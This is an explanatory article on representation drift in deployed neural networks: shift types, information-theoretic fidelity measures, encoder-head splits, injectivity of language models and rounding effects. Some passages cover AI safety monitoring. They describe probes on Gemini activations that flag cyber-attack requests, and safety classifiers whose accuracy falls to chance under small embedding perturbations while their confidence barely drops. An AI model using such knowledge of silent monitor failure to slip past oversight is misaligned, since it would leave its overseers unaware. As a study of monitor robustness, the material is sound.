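# Is representation drift in deployed neural networks unavoidable, and how is it measured?

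## What is representation drift, and what can drift in a deployed network?

Representation drift is a change over time in the internal features that a neural network computes from its inputs. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers set those weights by training on examples, then use the network on data that did not exist when training ended, such as next year's X-rays or recordings from a forest where nobody had placed a microphone before. People disagree about whether features that suited the training data must lose their usefulness as incoming data become less like it, partly because "drift" refers to at least three different things.

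### An encoder and a head

BirdNET, for example, is a network that identifies birds from sound. The BirdNET Team, a joint project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, says it covers more than 6,000 species and is used for anything from single recordings to continent-wide monitoring. The network's second-to-last layer produces a vector of numbers (320 of them in version 2.2), and its last layer turns that vector into one score per species. The vector is the network's representation of the clip, also called its "features" or "embedding". The layers up to and including the second-to-last form the encoder, which maps an input $x$ to a representation $z = f(x)$. The last layer is the head, which turns $z$ into a prediction.

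The representation is much smaller than the input. *Global birdsong embeddings enable superior transfer learning for bioacoustic classification* (2023) gives the figures for Perch, another bird-sound network. Five seconds of audio, at 32,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, take up 2.56 million bits. Perch reduces this to 1,280 features of 32 bits each, or about 41,000 bits, which is 1.6% of the input. The paper treats the embedding as lossy compression, in which the network keeps what separates the species and can discard the rest. Drift is a worry because the network learned from its training data which information it could discard.

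One encoder can serve many heads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the encoder and trained small classifiers, called probes, to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. The probe reads the activations at a middle layer, one vector $h_j$ for each of the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. In the simplest version the head is a single weight vector $w$:

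$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} h_j$$

If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before Gemini answers. A developer can refit $w$ without changing Gemini, or update Gemini while keeping an old $w$. Much of the confusion about drift comes from treating these two cases as the same.

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after deployment. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls such a model "locked" in its digital-health glossary and contrasts it with a "continual" model, which has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data arrive.

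### How the data can shift

In this example, the correct answer $y$ is the species on the recording. The data from any period follow a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which factors as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard name for a shift depends on which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Recorders move from a forest to a roadside; a robin's song still means a robin |
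| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Migrants leave in autumn, so the same songs turn up in other proportions |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | Taxonomists split a species in two, and old recordings get new labels |
| Continuous shift | Any of these, in many small steps that never settle | Nothing in particular | Species' ranges creep north every year while traffic noise grows |

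*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. Its medical examples include a scanner update that alters pixel intensities (covariate shift), a pandemic that changes the rate of pneumonia (label shift, which the paper calls target drift) and a revised blood-sugar threshold for a diagnosis (concept shift).

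These terms are used inconsistently. Rotalinti and colleagues class concept drift as "model drift", although in most of their examples the guidelines or the disease codes change and the model does not. Elsewhere, "feature drift" means a change in $P(x)$, as in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), where the "features" are the observed inputs, not learned activations. The categories also overlap. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$, so a change in how common each species is will normally change the right guess for any ambiguous clip, which makes most label shifts mild concept shifts too. For example, a muffled call that was probably a warbler in May is probably something else in November.

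### Information in bits

To claim that features lose value, one needs a measure of value. The usual one starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity:

$$H(y) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, since one can usually guess the result. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity on learning another:

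$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and announces the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the announcement and 0.47 bits after it, so the announcement gives about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

A network computes $z$ from $x$ alone, so $z$ cannot carry more information about $y$ than $x$ does. The exact account is

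$$I(x;y) = I(z;y) + I(x;y \mid z)$$

The term $I(z;y)$ is the feature fidelity, which measures how much information the representation $z$ carries about the target $y$ on current data. The term $I(x;y \mid z)$ is the information loss, which measures how much more information the input $x$ provides about $y$ once $z$ is known.

Fidelity can fall for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Wind on the microphone lowers $I(x;y)$ and may lower $I(z;y)$ too. A change in how often a species appears can have the same effect. If it goes from half of all clips to one in a hundred, $H(y)$ drops from 1 bit to 0.08, and even a perfect detector's features cannot carry more than 0.08 bits about the species' presence. Attributing a fall in $I(z;y)$ to the encoder therefore requires checking the information loss as well. In practice, people often fit a new head on current data and report its accuracy. This measures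 usable information, the part that a model of limited power, such as a linear head, can extract.

### Three things called drift

In input-driven drift, the encoder is fixed but the features change because the incoming data have changed. In model-driven drift, the same input produces different features because someone has updated the weights. Loss of feature fidelity is a decrease in how much information the features contain about the target. Each can happen without the other two.

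Input-driven drift alone does not always make classes harder to separate. Moving a BirdNET recorder to a roadside adds engine noise to every clip and shifts the feature vectors, but if they shift in directions unrelated to species, the species remain as easy to separate as before. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a comparable case in fraud detection, where the input distribution shifted over successive periods without a significant drop in performance. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell training-period records from later ones. Giving it the fraud labels did not help, as it should have if $P(y \mid x)$ had changed. Their fraud detector was an Isolation Forest, which is built from random decision trees and has no learned representation, so the two cases are comparable only in their inputs.

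Model-driven drift can also be harmless. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that compressing language models to 8-bit numbers moved their representations by 0.74% on the paper's own drift score, with negligible loss of accuracy. Rotation is another example. Multiplying every feature vector $z$ by the same rotation matrix $R$ changes almost every number in the vectors, but the rotation can be undone, so $I(Rz;y) = I(z;y)$. A refitted linear head does as well as the old one, because $(Rw)^{\top}(Rz) = w^{\top}z$. However, the stored head $w$ computes a different score when applied to the rotated features and may be useless.

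In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested stored heads. They took safety classifiers trained on fixed embeddings and perturbed the embeddings to imitate model updates. A perturbation of size 0.02, which they equate with a rotation of about one degree, cut the classifiers' ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, and 50% is chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, so the failure was hard to detect from confidence scores.

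The one-degree figure may not describe the drift that caused the collapse. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* defines three kinds of simulated drift: a rotation, a push of every vector in one shared direction, and independent noise on every coordinate. A shared push of 0.02 turns vectors of length 1 by about one degree, but it adds nearly the same constant to every score from a linear head, which leaves the ranking, and hence the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. Noise of 0.02 on each of, say, 1,024 coordinates has a total length of about 0.64 and turns a vector of length 1 by about 33 degrees. If noise caused the collapse, the perturbation was not small, and it destroyed some information as well as breaking the head.

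Fidelity can also fall without any change in the distribution of the features. Suppose the input is two coins, A and B, and the target is whether they match. A is always fair, but B always lands heads during training, so the target depends on A alone, and an encoder that keeps A and drops B retains the full 1 bit of information about the target. After deployment, B becomes fair too. This is pure covariate shift, because the rule connecting input to target has not changed, and the two coins together still determine the target. But A alone now carries no information about it, so $I(z;y)$ falls from 1 bit to 0 and the information loss rises from 0 to 1 bit. The weights and the distribution of $z$ are unchanged, so a monitor that uses only $z$ cannot detect the failure.

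Concept shift can have the same effect even when the inputs don't change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on risk-decision systems where the true outcome arrives late, lists this as a blind spot because monitoring the inputs gives no signal when $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not.

Poor performance is also a separate matter. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a study by de Vries and colleagues in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled patients. Their remedy is to recalibrate the decision threshold for the new software version. If moving the threshold is enough, then the threshold was in the wrong place, but the system's score still ranked the images usefully and the features behind it had kept much of their information.

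The question of whether drift is unavoidable differs for frozen and updated models. A frozen encoder cannot have model-driven drift, because it always maps the same clip to the same vector. Its inputs will still change, and its features will usually change with them, so the open question is whether fidelity has to fall. For an updated model, the question is whether updates can maintain fidelity on new data without disrupting the features that stored heads depend on.

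### Drift in brains and drift in engineering

In neuroscience, "representational drift" refers to gradual changes in what individual neurons respond to, seen in recordings that follow the same cells for weeks while the animal's behavior stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to artificial networks and defines drift as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. The weights change and the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$ differ between two points in time, while the inputs and outputs stay the same. The changes must also accumulate, so noise that averages out does not count.

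Under this definition, a network that gets worse at its task is not drifting. The authors call that forgetting, so they don't count as drift the large changes in activations when a network loses an old task while learning a new one. They also cite the neuroscientists Micou and O'Leary, who caution that the definition assumes identical inputs and behaviour at both times. Biology rarely provides these conditions, so experimenters need long periods and many samples.

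Engineers mostly use "drift" as a warning. The FDA glossary defines data drift as a change in the inputs a deployed model receives "which can cause the model's performance to degrade". A 2026 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, listed "representation shift" among the drifts that threaten reliability, alongside label and concept shift. Neuroscientists, by contrast, define drift as harmless. Drift in their sense is also purely model-driven, so a frozen network has none of it, and evidence that brains drift is not evidence that deployed networks decay. Drift is not universal even in brains. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite bats whose spatial coding stays exceptionally stable on fixed flight routes.

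### Separating the data's share from the model's

When the inputs and the weights both change, an operator sees only the combined effect. Monitors typically compare a window of recent inputs with a reference window of normal ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) encodes both windows with an embedding function $g_\theta$ that uses the current weights $\theta$. Re-encoding the reference inputs after each update keeps changes in the weights out of the comparison. If new features are instead compared with vectors saved before the update, the result mixes changes in the inputs with changes in the weights.

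*Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions* (ICLR 2026) proposes a way to split drift into an environment-driven term, defined by changing the data while the encoder stays fixed, and a model-driven term, defined by changing the encoder while the data stays fixed. It treats the encoder as a node in a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables influence which and can be used to work out the effect of setting one by hand. The method estimates both terms without needing the same inputs encoded before and after the update.

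The order of the two steps affects the answer. Suppose a feature is $z = ax$, an update changes $a$ from 1 to 2, and the average input rises from 1 to 3. The average feature then rises from 1 to 6. If the data change first, they account for 2 of the 5 units and the model for 3. If the model changes first, it accounts for 1 and the data for 4. *Causal Analysis of Representation Drift for Robust Deployment*, whose abstract is nearly identical, adds an attribution that does not depend on order. It is modeled on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over all orders, and in this example would attribute 3 units to the data and 2 to the model.

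The split is well defined only under an assumption that both papers call relative identifiability. Some such assumption is necessary because doubled inputs and doubled weights look the same from the before and after feature vectors alone, so no method could tell how much each contributed to the change. The assumption presumably rules out such cases, but an operator has to consider whether it holds for their system. A simpler solution is to keep the old weights and a sample of old inputs, run the old and new encoders on both the old and new inputs, and compare the four combinations.

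### The claim under test

Suppose an encoder $f$, with $z = f(x)$, stays fixed while the input distribution $P_t(x)$ keeps changing from one period $t$ to the next. We hold the rule $P(y \mid x)$ constant, because a change in the rule can make any features obsolete, which would make the question trivial. Under these conditions, the fidelity in period $t$, $I_t(z;y)$, does not have to fall for every encoder and every sequence of input distributions. If the recorders move to a quieter site each month, for example, the inputs keep shifting, but the features may well become more informative. A claim worth testing therefore has to specify the encoders and the sequences of input distributions for which fidelity must fall. It also has to distinguish the information that the encoder discards, $I_t(x;y \mid z)$, from the information that the inputs no longer contain.

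## Does a fixed network lose information as its inputs drift?

The simplest argument that a fixed network must decay starts from the data processing inequality, the standard name for the rule that features cannot carry more information about the target than the input does:

$$I(y;z) \le I(y;x)$$

The inequality holds because the difference between its two sides is the information loss, which cannot be negative. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, point out that the two sides are equal if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the features $z$ determine the input $x$. They can also be equal for an encoder that merges different inputs, if $z$ predicts the label as well as $x$ does.

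A fixed network does not lose more information simply because time passes. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, information about $y$ cannot increase from one layer to the next. Losses can accumulate across layers but not from month to month, because each month's recordings enter at the first layer and are not computed from the previous month's features. The amount lost can still rise or fall as the inputs change. Similarly, a photocopier with a slightly blurred lens blurs every original by the same amount, but the copies become harder to read if the originals arrive in smaller print, and easier to read if the print gets larger again.

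The inequality $I_t(y;z) \le I_t(y;x)$ holds in every period $t$, but it doesn't relate period $t$ to period $t+1$. Majumdar (2026) uses it in this static way in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The paper defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as $I(x;y)/H(y)$, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and shows that no model of any size or architecture can exceed it. The ceiling depends on the task distribution and may be higher for a different one. Majumdar shows that adding relevant context to the input raises it.

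### Lost information and a stale head

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, separate the damage that the encoder does from the damage that the head does. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which here is the average number of bits by which the model's log loss exceeds that of the best possible predictions. Write $p$ for the true probabilities on the test data and $q$ for the model's. Their Proposition 2 is

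$$\underbrace{D(p_{y|x}\,\|\,q_{y|x})}_{\text{test error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{I(x;y \mid z)}_{\text{information loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(p_{y|z}\,\|\,q_{y|z})}_{\text{head's error on the features}}$$

For a deterministic encoder, which always gives the same features for the same input, the two sides are equal. To see why, split the log ratio by inserting $p(y \mid z)$:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid z)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid z)} + \log\frac{p(y \mid z)}{q(y \mid z)}$$

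The two terms on the right, averaged over the test data, are the information loss and the head's error. Refitting the head on current data can reduce its error to zero if the head is flexible enough, but only a different encoder can reduce the information loss.

Keeping more information does not guarantee a smaller test error. Federici and colleagues also prove that no predictor can be perfect on both training and test data if the relation between input and label differs between them. In that case, an encoder may do better by dropping the part of the input whose relation to the label changed, but this reason for discarding information disappears when the relation stays fixed. They add that the same features are usually informative in training and testing, so reducing the loss on one generally reduces it on the other. This is an empirical expectation, and counterexamples are easy to construct.

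### Day and night

Suppose each input consists of three bits, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$. The bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and fair, and $x_3$ is 0 by day and 1 at night. The label equals $x_1$ by day and $x_2$ at night. A developer trains an encoder only on daytime data, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$, so its output is $z = x_1$.

After deployment, a share $p$ of the inputs come from the night. By day, $x_1$ always matches the label. At night it matches half the time, by luck. It is therefore wrong on a share $p/2$ of all inputs, and the fidelity is

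$$I(y;z) = 1 - h(p/2), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $h$ is binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. For comparison, a second encoder keeps all three bits, but its head also learned by day and uses only $x_1$.

| Night share $p$ | Fidelity when $z = x_1$ | Fidelity when $z$ keeps all three bits | Accuracy of the daytime head on either encoder |
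|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.714 bits | 1 bit | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.189 bits | 1 bit | 75% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |

The input always determines the label by the same rule here, so $I(y;x)$ stays at 1 bit. Any shortfall from 1 bit in the second column of the table is information that the encoder discarded. Discarding it did not hurt performance in training, so no measurement on daytime labels would have revealed the loss. Information also falls fastest when night inputs first appear. A night share of one tenth removes 29% of the information but lowers accuracy by only five points.

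The decline reverses if the inputs drift back, because fidelity depends on the current value of $p$ and not on the encoder's age. If the night share rises from 0.1 in summer to 0.5 in winter and then returns to 0.1, fidelity falls from 0.714 bits to 0.189 and then returns to 0.714, without any change to the weights.

Suppose that the daytime head gives 99% probability to the label $x_1$, and that $p = 0.5$. Both networks make the same prediction on every input, so both have a test error of 1.67 bits, and their original outputs can't show which one could be fully repaired by refitting the head. In the decomposition, the error of the encoder that kept only $x_1$ consists of 0.81 bits of information loss and 0.86 bits of head error, so a perfect refit of the head leaves 0.81 bits. For the encoder that kept everything, all 1.67 bits are head error, and a perfect refit removes them.

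### When some future ruins the features

The example generalizes. Suppose an encoder merges two inputs $a$ and $b$, so that $f(a) = f(b)$, although their correct labels differ. If half of the future inputs are $a$ and half are $b$, the two labels are equally likely and the input determines which is correct, so $I(y;x) = 1$ bit. But the features $z$ are constant, so $I(y;z) = 0$. Even if $a$ and $b$ only give the label different probabilities, the input still carries some information about the label, and the features carry none.

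Suppose the encoder is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same features. Then $z$ determines $x$, so $P(y \mid z) = P(y \mid x)$ under every input distribution, and the information loss is zero in every period.

Some encoders fall between these cases. An encoder that merges inputs only when they give the label the same probabilities also loses no information about the label, however the inputs drift. An extreme example is an encoder that outputs the correct label and discards everything else. Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody can design such an encoder for unseen data without knowing the labels there. The guarantee also covers only one target. If an encoder merges all the songs of one bird species, its features can still be used to count species, but a new head trained on them can't tell individual birds apart.

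Real encoders map vast numbers of possible inputs to the same output. Perch, the bird-sound network, produces a feature vector with only 1.6% as many bits as the input clip, so there are on average roughly $2^{2{,}500{,}000}$ possible recordings for every possible vector. Almost all of these are noise that no microphone will ever pick up, so the count doesn't establish that any particular pair of real songs shares a vector, let alone that clips sharing a vector come from different species.

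So the proof is weaker than it may look. It shows that *some* future defeats a merging encoder, and the future it uses, two inputs repeated forever, is absurd. For actual drift the useful quantity is the size of the loss. When the input determines the label,

$$I_t(x;y \mid z) = \sum_{z} P_t(z)\, H_t(y \mid z)$$

which is the average uncertainty about the label within each group of merged inputs. Drift does damage when it moves data into groups with mixed labels, or when it mixes a group in which only one label used to occur. In the example, the group with $x_1 = 0$ contains two daytime inputs, both with label 0, and two night inputs, one with each label. Drift that shuffles data within unmixed groups costs nothing, and drift out of mixed groups raises fidelity. Anyone who wants to prove decay needs a further premise about where the data will go.

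Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reached the same obstacle from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from labelled data in one setting to unlabelled data in another. Many methods in that field train encoders whose features have the same distribution in both settings, on the assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both. Johansson and colleagues observe that the assumption need not survive the encoding. With $f^{-1}(z)$ for the set of inputs that the encoder maps to $z$,

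$$P_t(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{f^{-1}(z)} P(y \mid x)\, P_t(x)\, dx}{\int_{f^{-1}(z)} P_t(x)\, dx}$$

When a fixed encoder maps several inputs to the same features, the label probabilities given those features are an average of the true rule over those inputs, weighted by how common each input currently is. When the weights change, the average generally changes too. Pure covariate shift in the inputs, where the true rule stays fixed, thus becomes concept shift in the features, where the relationship between features and labels changes. Only an invertible encoder avoids this for every possible shift.

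Their first example uses points in a square centred at zero, where the label is 1 if a point's second coordinate is positive. The training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the later points lie in the other two. The encoder keeps only one coordinate, which can be either the first or the second. Both choices allow perfect accuracy in training, because in those two quarters the second coordinate is positive exactly when the first is negative. Both also give features with the same distribution before and after the shift. Yet a head that learned to use the first coordinate is wrong on every later point. The labelled training data and unlabelled new data together provide no way to tell which encoder will fail.

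Accuracy falls to zero in this example, whereas in the day-and-night example it never drops below 50%. But this shift loses less information, because the first coordinate still carries its full bit about the label, with the sign reversed. The failure is entirely in the head, and refitting it would restore full accuracy. Information disappears only if points from all four quarters arrive together. When they are equally common, the sign of the first coordinate is independent of the label.

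Since invertibility is the one property that protects against every shift, Nguyen and colleagues propose training for it. They add a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the input from the features, and penalise the reconstruction error $R$. Their first proposition includes the bound

$$I_{\text{new}}(y;z) \;\ge\; I_{\text{new}}(y;x) - Q(R)$$

where $Q(R)$ is the largest information loss compatible with a reconstruction error of $R$ on the new data, and $Q(0) = 0$. If the features suffice to rebuild the new inputs perfectly, they have lost nothing about any label.

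Reconstruction training can reduce error only on data that already exist. In the day-and-night example, reconstructing daytime inputs forces the encoder to keep $x_2$, which predicting the label alone did not require. But $x_3$ is always 0 by day, so the decoder can fill it in without using the features. The resulting encoder, $z = (x_1, x_2)$, loses nothing by day but can leave the label ambiguous at night. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, the label is certain, but when they differ, it depends on the missing $x_3$. The fidelity is therefore $1 - h(p)/2$, or half a bit when day and night are equally common. With the usual squared-error penalty, an encoder can also drop a faint bird call and still have a low reconstruction error, because the call makes up very little of the recording's energy.

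Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that no encoder can minimise both reconstruction error and the mismatch between old and new feature distributions. Their second proposition establishes only that the smallest achievable mismatch never rises as the permitted reconstruction error grows, which is a weaker result. The two goals do not conflict when the domains are identical. When the domains differ, an invertible encoder preserves the difference, and removing it means discarding information. Methods that force features from old and new data to look alike therefore work against methods that protect against information loss.

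### Image networks that discard nothing

It was once a common view that image classifiers work well because they throw away irrelevant detail layer by layer. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether they have to. Their network splits the signal into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and each block computes

$$u' = S(v), \qquad v' = u + F(v)$$

where $S$ is a reversible rearrangement of the numbers and $F$ is an ordinary stack of convolutions, the standard operations of image networks. To run the block backwards, apply the inverse of $S$ to $u'$ to get $v$, compute $F(v)$ again, and subtract it from $v'$ to get $u$. $F$ itself can be as lossy as one likes, since nothing ever has to invert it.

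On ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network assigns photographs to 1,000 categories, the injective version had an error rate of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, though it needed 181 million parameters against ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters, whose features contain exactly as many numbers as the image, had an error rate of 26.7%. An encoder can therefore achieve high accuracy without discarding information, which removes one possible argument that loss is inevitable.

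However, the guarantee holds only up to the last invertible block. i-RevNet then averages the features over all positions in the image, which is not an invertible step, and applies the linear head. If "the representation" means the short vector that the head receives, as it does for BirdNET, then i-RevNet's representation can lose information too. To be safe against future shifts, an operator would have to save the feature array from before the averaging, and that array takes as much space as the image.

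Jacobsen and colleagues also found that the inverse is very sensitive to small changes in the features along many directions. Many visible differences between images become tiny differences between feature vectors. These differences are preserved in exact arithmetic, but a little noise in the features could make them undetectable.

### Language models are injective, almost surely

The strongest result against inevitable loss concerns language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Here the input is a prompt $s$ of at most $K$ tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the representation $r(s;\theta)$ is the final-layer vector at the last token, which the model uses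 to predict what comes next. $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The theorem assumes that the weights start from random values with a probability density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for every pair of prompts.

The proof rests on a property called real-analyticity: near every point, the function equals a convergent power series. The parts of a transformer (matrix products, exponentials, normalisation, smooth activation functions) all have this property as functions of the weights, and so does any finite combination of them. Fix two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their representations,

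$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, much as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere", and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ at the last token, the chosen weights pass that token's embedding straight through the network. If the prompts differ earlier, the weights are set so that an attention head, the component that copies information between positions, attends almost entirely to the first mismatch.

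Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making this pair collide. The same is true for all pairs of prompts of at most $K$ tokens together, because there are finitely many such pairs and a finite union of zero-volume sets has zero volume. Training doesn't change this. A gradient descent step applies a smooth map to the weights, which can stretch and bend regions of weight space but, outside a set of zero volume, cannot flatten a region with positive volume into one with zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the weights still have a probability density, so the probability of a collision is still zero.

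The theorem covers every prompt that the vocabulary can express, including prompts about subjects that did not exist during training. Within its assumptions, a frozen transformer in exact arithmetic therefore loses no information however its inputs drift, and $I_t(x;y \mid z) = 0$ for every future distribution of prompts and every target.

Nikolaou and colleagues then searched real models for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, computer code and a mixed corpus, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. No two vectors were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, the threshold for a collision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In a harsher test on GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Gemma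 3, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the resulting vectors. They again found no collisions, in over 343 billion pairs per model.

These tests cover a negligible fraction of all prompts, so the claim depends mainly on the proof, which has exceptions. Someone can create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are not real-analytic, though Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activations in modern language models are. They leave image and music transformers as an open problem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, which is closer to how developers train real models. But von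 Strauss notes that the argument does not cover some common training steps, including clipping weights or gradients and updating weights in low precision.

### Rounding brings the losses back

Computers store features with a limited number of digits, which changes the answer because different inputs can be rounded to the same representation. GPT-2 Small's representation has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of 50,257 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens can carry about 16,000 bits. There are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. But nearly all possible prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, so this counting argument again doesn't show whether prompts that people actually write share vectors.

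A modified day-and-night encoder shows the general problem. Let $z = x_1 + 0.00001\,x_2 + 0.000001\,x_3$. Each of the eight inputs gives a different $z$, so the encoder is injective and loses no information. But rounding $z$ to three decimal places leaves only $x_1$, and nobody would notice the difference by day.

Von Strauss makes this precise with the margin $m$, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a set. If rounding moves every vector by less than $m/2$, no two of them can meet. For $d$ features and a rounding step of $\delta$, it suffices that

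$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Nikolaou and colleagues measured a last-layer margin of 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 features, so a rounding step below about 0.0097 is safe for the prompts they tested. Larger steps may also be safe, because the condition assumes rounding in the worst direction. Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models on prompts from film reviews and web text, and found no collisions at full precision or with 8-bit features, and a small number with 4-bit features, mostly in the deeper layers.

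Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after compressing models to 4 bits, and distances even grew, from 1.274 to 2.281 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This is compatible with von Strauss's result because Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the weights, while von Strauss rounded the features. Compressing the weights gives a different function whose outputs can still take finely spaced values, whereas rounding the features merges nearby vectors directly.

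Some inputs are much harder to keep apart than a random sample suggests. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when two prompts differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, their last-token vectors become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. When they gave Google's Gemma 7B prompts ending in long runs of the digit 1, the difference between the vectors for $n$ and $n+1$ digits approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. With varied digits the vectors converged more slowly, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

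This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, since the distances stay above zero in exact arithmetic. It is also consistent with the finding by Nikolaou and colleagues that the smallest distance in GPT-2 levels off as prompts lengthen, because they sampled ordinary text and code, whereas Barbero and colleagues chose pairs that were as hard as possible to distinguish. Von Strauss's measurements fall between these results, with the closest pairs getting closer as contexts lengthen. For a deployed model, the risk of collisions therefore depends on how the inputs drift. A shift to new vocabulary or subjects gives no particular reason to expect collisions, but a shift towards long, repetitive machine logs, read in low precision, might.

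### Distinguishable is not the same as readable

Even without rounding, the injectivity theorem doesn't show that a network's features are useful, because it also holds before training. A transformer with random weights is injective too, so in exact arithmetic its features contain all the information that the prompt has about any target. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from the internal vectors to the model's output probabilities, under the same assumptions. If the extension holds, a model's next-token probabilities also identify the whole prompt, even when its top prediction is wrong. So when people ask whether features keep their value, they must mean something other than how much information the features contain.

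Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that fits the question better. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They replace this reader with a limited set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear heads, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid z) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y \mid z)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(z \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid z)$$

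Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid z)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve using $z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(y)$ is the lowest achievable without $z$. The usable information is the difference between them, which equals mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor.

Their main example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it carries as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but any realistic reader can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, no processing can increase the mutual information. A good encoder likewise increases the information that a linear head can use. The pixels of a photograph contain at least as much information about its subject as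 any features computed from them, but a linear head can't get much of it from the pixels directly.

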